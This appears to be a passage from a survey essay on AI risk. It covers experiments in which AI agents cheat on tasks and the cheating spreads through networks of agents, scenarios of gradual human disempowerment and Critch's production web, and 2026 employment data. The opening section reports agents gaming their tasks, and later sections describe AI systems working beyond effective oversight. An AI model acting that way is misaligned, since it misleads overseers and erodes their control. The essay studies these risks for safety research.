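A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a warning in the team's chat reduced cheats from 54 in 84 to 18. In another experiment, where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. This suggests that a many-actor world needs inspectors who get the first few cases right, because others may learn from an approved violation what they can get away with. Keeping rejected cheats out of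 sight would also help, though Vaid didn't test this.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest work. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Where cheating did spread, honest agents that stayed silent did little to contain it. Three rounds after the first cheating appeared, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings.

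## Gradual disempowerment in a competitive economy

People in a many-actor world could lose power even if that world avoided war, kept hackers in check and stopped its AI agents from learning to cheat. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup, a rogue AI or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. In this scenario, companies, governments and ordinary people keep handing tasks to AI because it is cheaper or better. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, but eventually nothing important depends on people.

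People sometimes influence large institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also have influence because institutions need them, as companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever had to do without it.

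### Economy, culture and state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and payments for labour about 60% of national income, so people supply most of the work and most of the demand. AI that did most jobs more cheaply would reduce both, since people who lose their wages have less to spend. Employers have other reasons to switch to AI. They can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. Students who expect AI to take over a profession may not train for that profession, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

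People might not get much warning from wages. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first, while some tasks still require people, then collapse even before AI can do every task.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues consider, people get richer through investments or a basic income but direct less and less of the economy. This resembles the Apex story, in which people are comfortable but powerless, except that nobody planned it. In the more extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

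Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers usually lost them, which limited the damage. If AI systems write, pass on and read most of what circulates, an idea could thrive while harming everyone who believes it. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and even another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, now adopts the character after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that a culture could survive without a human audience.

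The state needs people to pay taxes, fight and administer the law. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the growth of public schooling and political rights. The "intelligence curse" describes what happens when the taxes come from AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues add that the law could become unreadable. If AI drafts legislation and advises politicians on what existing law means, citizens may need AI to understand the rules they live under, and officials may need more AI to check the systems that draft and advise. The Apex executives had to bias the government's advisers to get their way, but here voters and politicians would lose control over what the government was doing even if the advisers were honest.

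### How loss in one system speeds loss in the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can do harm, though people usually expect the systems to correct each other, with the state regulating companies and public opinion restraining the state. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes. Companies that replace people with AI will have a similar reason to lobby for rules that allow it, and the profits from those rules will pay for more lobbying.

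Fixing one system can also mean relying more on another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People keep their living standards, but they now depend on the government for their income, and it no longer depends on them for revenue. Regulating AI-generated media has a similar drawback, because it gives the government more influence over what people read.

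*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment starts with culture, because culture shapes the values that people use to govern everything else. The evidence so far doesn't favour the view that culture comes first. Hidden persuasion by a chatbot hardly moved opinion on basic income, whereas companies already have strong financial reasons to automate.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI that works independently. In that earlier period, workers who use AI well might gain influence at the expense of those who don't, and the workers who gain would have little reason to resist the change.

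All of this requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people in nearly every important role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled before then, people would keep some leverage.

### Andrew Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told a more concrete version of this story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies buy software that helps managers run their staff, and the managers find it can do almost all of their own jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated ones, in materials, property, construction and utilities, trade increasingly with each other until they can operate without anyone else. Critch calls this network a "production web". Within a few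 years it replaces most of its workers, who get very generous retirement packages.

People are pleased at first because goods become extremely cheap. The companies then find human banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Lawsuits fail because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals, their facilities are too well defended, and too necessary, to shut down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

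In one version of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or become less important. Some people ask their governments to shut down the web, which would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Likewise, fixing or shutting down one company would change little if the others still had to compete. The comparison explains the idea well, but Critch wrote every version of the scenario, so their shared ending doesn't show that real economies would end up the same way.

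The ending is the least convincing part. An obedient AI that could secure electricity for a factory could also secure food and air for the factory's owners, and it would warn them if they were about to run out. Governments regulate companies over much smaller threats than human extinction, and their own AI would warn them too.

One reply is that competition can erode obedience. Suppose a board meets regularly with the AI that runs its company to correct the AI's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. Every board would prefer that all companies kept such meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. The AI has followed its instructions throughout, but the board now knows much less about what it is doing. Critics answer that an AI that does harm whenever nobody checks was never really obedient. That seems right for lethal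 harm, but it is less clear for many small compromises that the board would have disliked but tolerated. This makes human loss of control more plausible than human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, in addition to the risk from other dangers. The estimate is a personal judgement, and few of the steps behind it can be tested.

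### The yearly cost of keeping people in charge

These stories assume that keeping people in charge is expensive enough to matter. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms where people make the important decisions, and half from firms that leave them to AI. Because their decisions take longer, the human-led firms lose a fraction c of their output each year relative to their rivals. After t years, their share of the industry is:

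Share = (1 − c)^t / [1 + (1 − c)^t]

| Yearly cost of human control | Share after 10 years | Share after 30 years | Time until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 49% | About 2,200 years |
| 1% | 47% | 43% | About 220 years |
| 5% | 37% | 18% | 43 years |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1% | 10 years |

Competition hardly matters over any period that people plan for if the rate is 0.1% a year, but at 20% the human-led firms nearly vanish within about 18 years.

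The cost depends on what people insist on, and merely supporting them could be cheap. Suppose people own half of all capital, spend 5% of the income from it and reinvest the rest, while their rivals reinvest everything. If capital's growth rate is proportional to the share of income reinvested, then by the time the rivals' capital has grown 10,000-fold, people's capital will have grown 10,000^0.95, or about 6,300-fold. People would still own 39% of the total and be enormously rich.

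Having people approve every decision would put a company at a far greater disadvantage, and the disadvantage would grow as AI got faster. A company can wait a week for approval if its rivals also take a week, but not if they take a minute. People might settle for setting a company's goals and reviewing the results once a year. This limited control could slow the company little enough to survive competition, provided the reviewers could understand what the company had done.

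If a law requires every firm in a country to keep people in charge, no firm loses business to a domestic rival by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI can own, and taxes on AI revenue that subsidise human participation. They expect these measures to be stopgaps, because companies will look for ways around them and other countries may not adopt them. If some countries don't, the strongest economies might be those where people have the least power.

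But a country with a small share of the world economy can still govern itself, much as Bostrom's communities keep what they value when they refuse to join an unchecked evolutionary race. The danger is that a much stronger neighbour may not leave it alone. How much a country loses by falling behind therefore depends on whether it can defend itself cheaply, which Herd and cousin_it disagreed about.

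### Owners and voters

One objection is that people would still own the companies. Most shareholders today know little about what their companies do from day to day, but they still get the profits. As long as AI is obedient and can't own property, somebody will be entitled to the production web's earnings and able to tell it to stop. On this view, competition would leave power with a small class of wealthy owners, which would be bad for everyone else, but some people would still be in control.

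Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's reply that ownership doesn't guarantee power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were people too, so the example doesn't show that owners as a whole can lose power to machines. A better reply is that an owner who learns that their company is doing harm to keep up with its competitors can stop only that company, and the competitors will carry on and take its customers.

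Voters could tax or regulate every company at once, which no single owner can do. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this argument in defence of its proposal for "A-corps", legal entities for AI agents that could accumulate resources of their own. It says that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Taxing AI might also do less economic damage than taxing people, because people may respond to higher taxes by working less and enjoying more leisure, which an AI may have no use for.

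The right to vote may be worth less once a government no longer needs its voters. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose their reason to serve citizens. (A token is a small chunk of text that a language model processes.) The paper supports this by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is a poor description of Saudi Arabia and Oman, Gulf states that gave their citizens large handouts in 2011. The argument for acting early doesn't depend on that claim, because a tax already in place, with millions of people receiving the proceeds, would be much harder to abolish than a new one would be to prevent.

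### A cheap representative against an expensive one

People might also defend themselves with AI of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing AI delegates that argue faithfully for a person's interests. But Kulveit later argued in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that these wouldn't be enough.

Companies and governments would also have AI representatives, and could afford better ones. Large companies can already hire better lawyers than most people, but those lawyers are human, so a clever individual with a good case has some chance of outwitting them. If one side uses a cheap AI model and the other runs the best available model for as long as it likes, Kulveit expects the side with the cheap model to lose.

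The size of this advantage is uncertain. Extra computing power doesn't help if a dispute has a clear answer that any competent model can find. Kulveit admits that nobody has a good theory of how a difference in ability affects the outcome of a negotiation, and that a planned series of experiments was cut to almost nothing for lack of money. Procedural rules could also narrow the gap. In the work by Hackenburg and colleagues, a limit on messages narrowed the gap between the AI and the coached debaters.

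Even equally capable representatives might not be enough. A company's AIs can share information and follow one strategy, while a million citizens' AIs serve a million people who want different things. The agents in *Worse Together* had this difficulty even with an overnight computing budget. But AI could also help people with a common interest find each other and make binding agreements much faster than a union or campaign can today.

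Kulveit concludes that personal representatives are worth having, but that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. One reader suggested that the government could run the representatives and give every citizen an equally powerful one. The representatives would debate under fixed rules, like a legislature as large as the population. The government would have to ban people from running stronger AI privately, since rich or reckless people could otherwise do so. The proposal would make citizens more equal, but they would depend heavily on whoever ran the system, so it would need safeguards against the government as well as the government's protection.

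### Reversing the drift

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. People who delegate nearly everything to AI don't meet this definition if they can still change the goals, rules and authority of the systems they rely on.

A single controller could choose to restore the public's power, but the public could do nothing if it refused. In a production web, nobody has the authority to hand power back, but the public wouldn't need to overthrow anyone to recover it, at least early on. Legislatures, courts and unions still work while people are gradually losing power, and politicians and business owners have reason to use them because they would lose control too. However, each year's change may look too small to justify a disruptive response, and by the time it looks serious,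 too many people may depend on the automated companies to let anyone close them.

A single authority could stop this kind of competition. If it made every firm in the world keep people in charge, even a 20% cost would drive nobody out of business. With no foreign rivals, it could also take its time over decisions. But people would have only the power the authority chose to leave them, which might not be much. Its leaders could also gradually lose control by relying on AI advice they no longer understood, because delegating is convenient even without competitors.

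An agreement among the strongest states would remove much of the competitive pressure without creating a single ruler. Only a few countries would have to join, because so much of the AI industry is in the United States and China. The strongest states avoided nuclear war when the danger was immediate and obvious. Gradual disempowerment may be more like climate change, where governments have had detailed warnings for decades and still haven't done enough. Support for an agreement would also depend on how much it slowed growth. A state might accept growing 1% a year more slowly to preserve its citizens' power, but it would hardly accept 20% if it suspected its rival of cheating.

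### Jobs and hiring in 2026

If gradual disempowerment is easiest to reverse early, it matters how far it has already gone. Employment data partly show this, because people have leverage when they can withhold necessary work.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Since November 2022, employment of this age group had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest (0.89/1.10 is 0.81), so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations. Experienced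 workers had no comparable gap, and base pay had hardly changed.

The losses were concentrated in work that AI tends to automate. Employment was flat or rising in work where people mostly use AI to help them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on practical know-how.

They don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

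Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment didn't differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. In Canada, employment generally grew in both exposed and unexposed occupations between November 2022 and December 2025, according to Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026). A later Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. The Bank of Canada found that workers in highly exposed occupations had faced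 a growing risk of unemployment since 2019, mainly because those without a job had more trouble finding one. That rise began three years before ChatGPT was released, so AI may explain only part of it.

Workers as a whole still have most of their economic leverage. If AI is causing the weaker hiring, employers are reducing their dependence on workers without dismissing anyone. That gives unions little to strike over, and graduates who were never hired have no work to withhold. Firms that stop training beginners will also have fewer experienced workers in ten years, which would give them another reason to rely on AI.

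Job figures also don't show changes in who makes decisions. A company could keep all its employees while letting AI choose its investments. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes.
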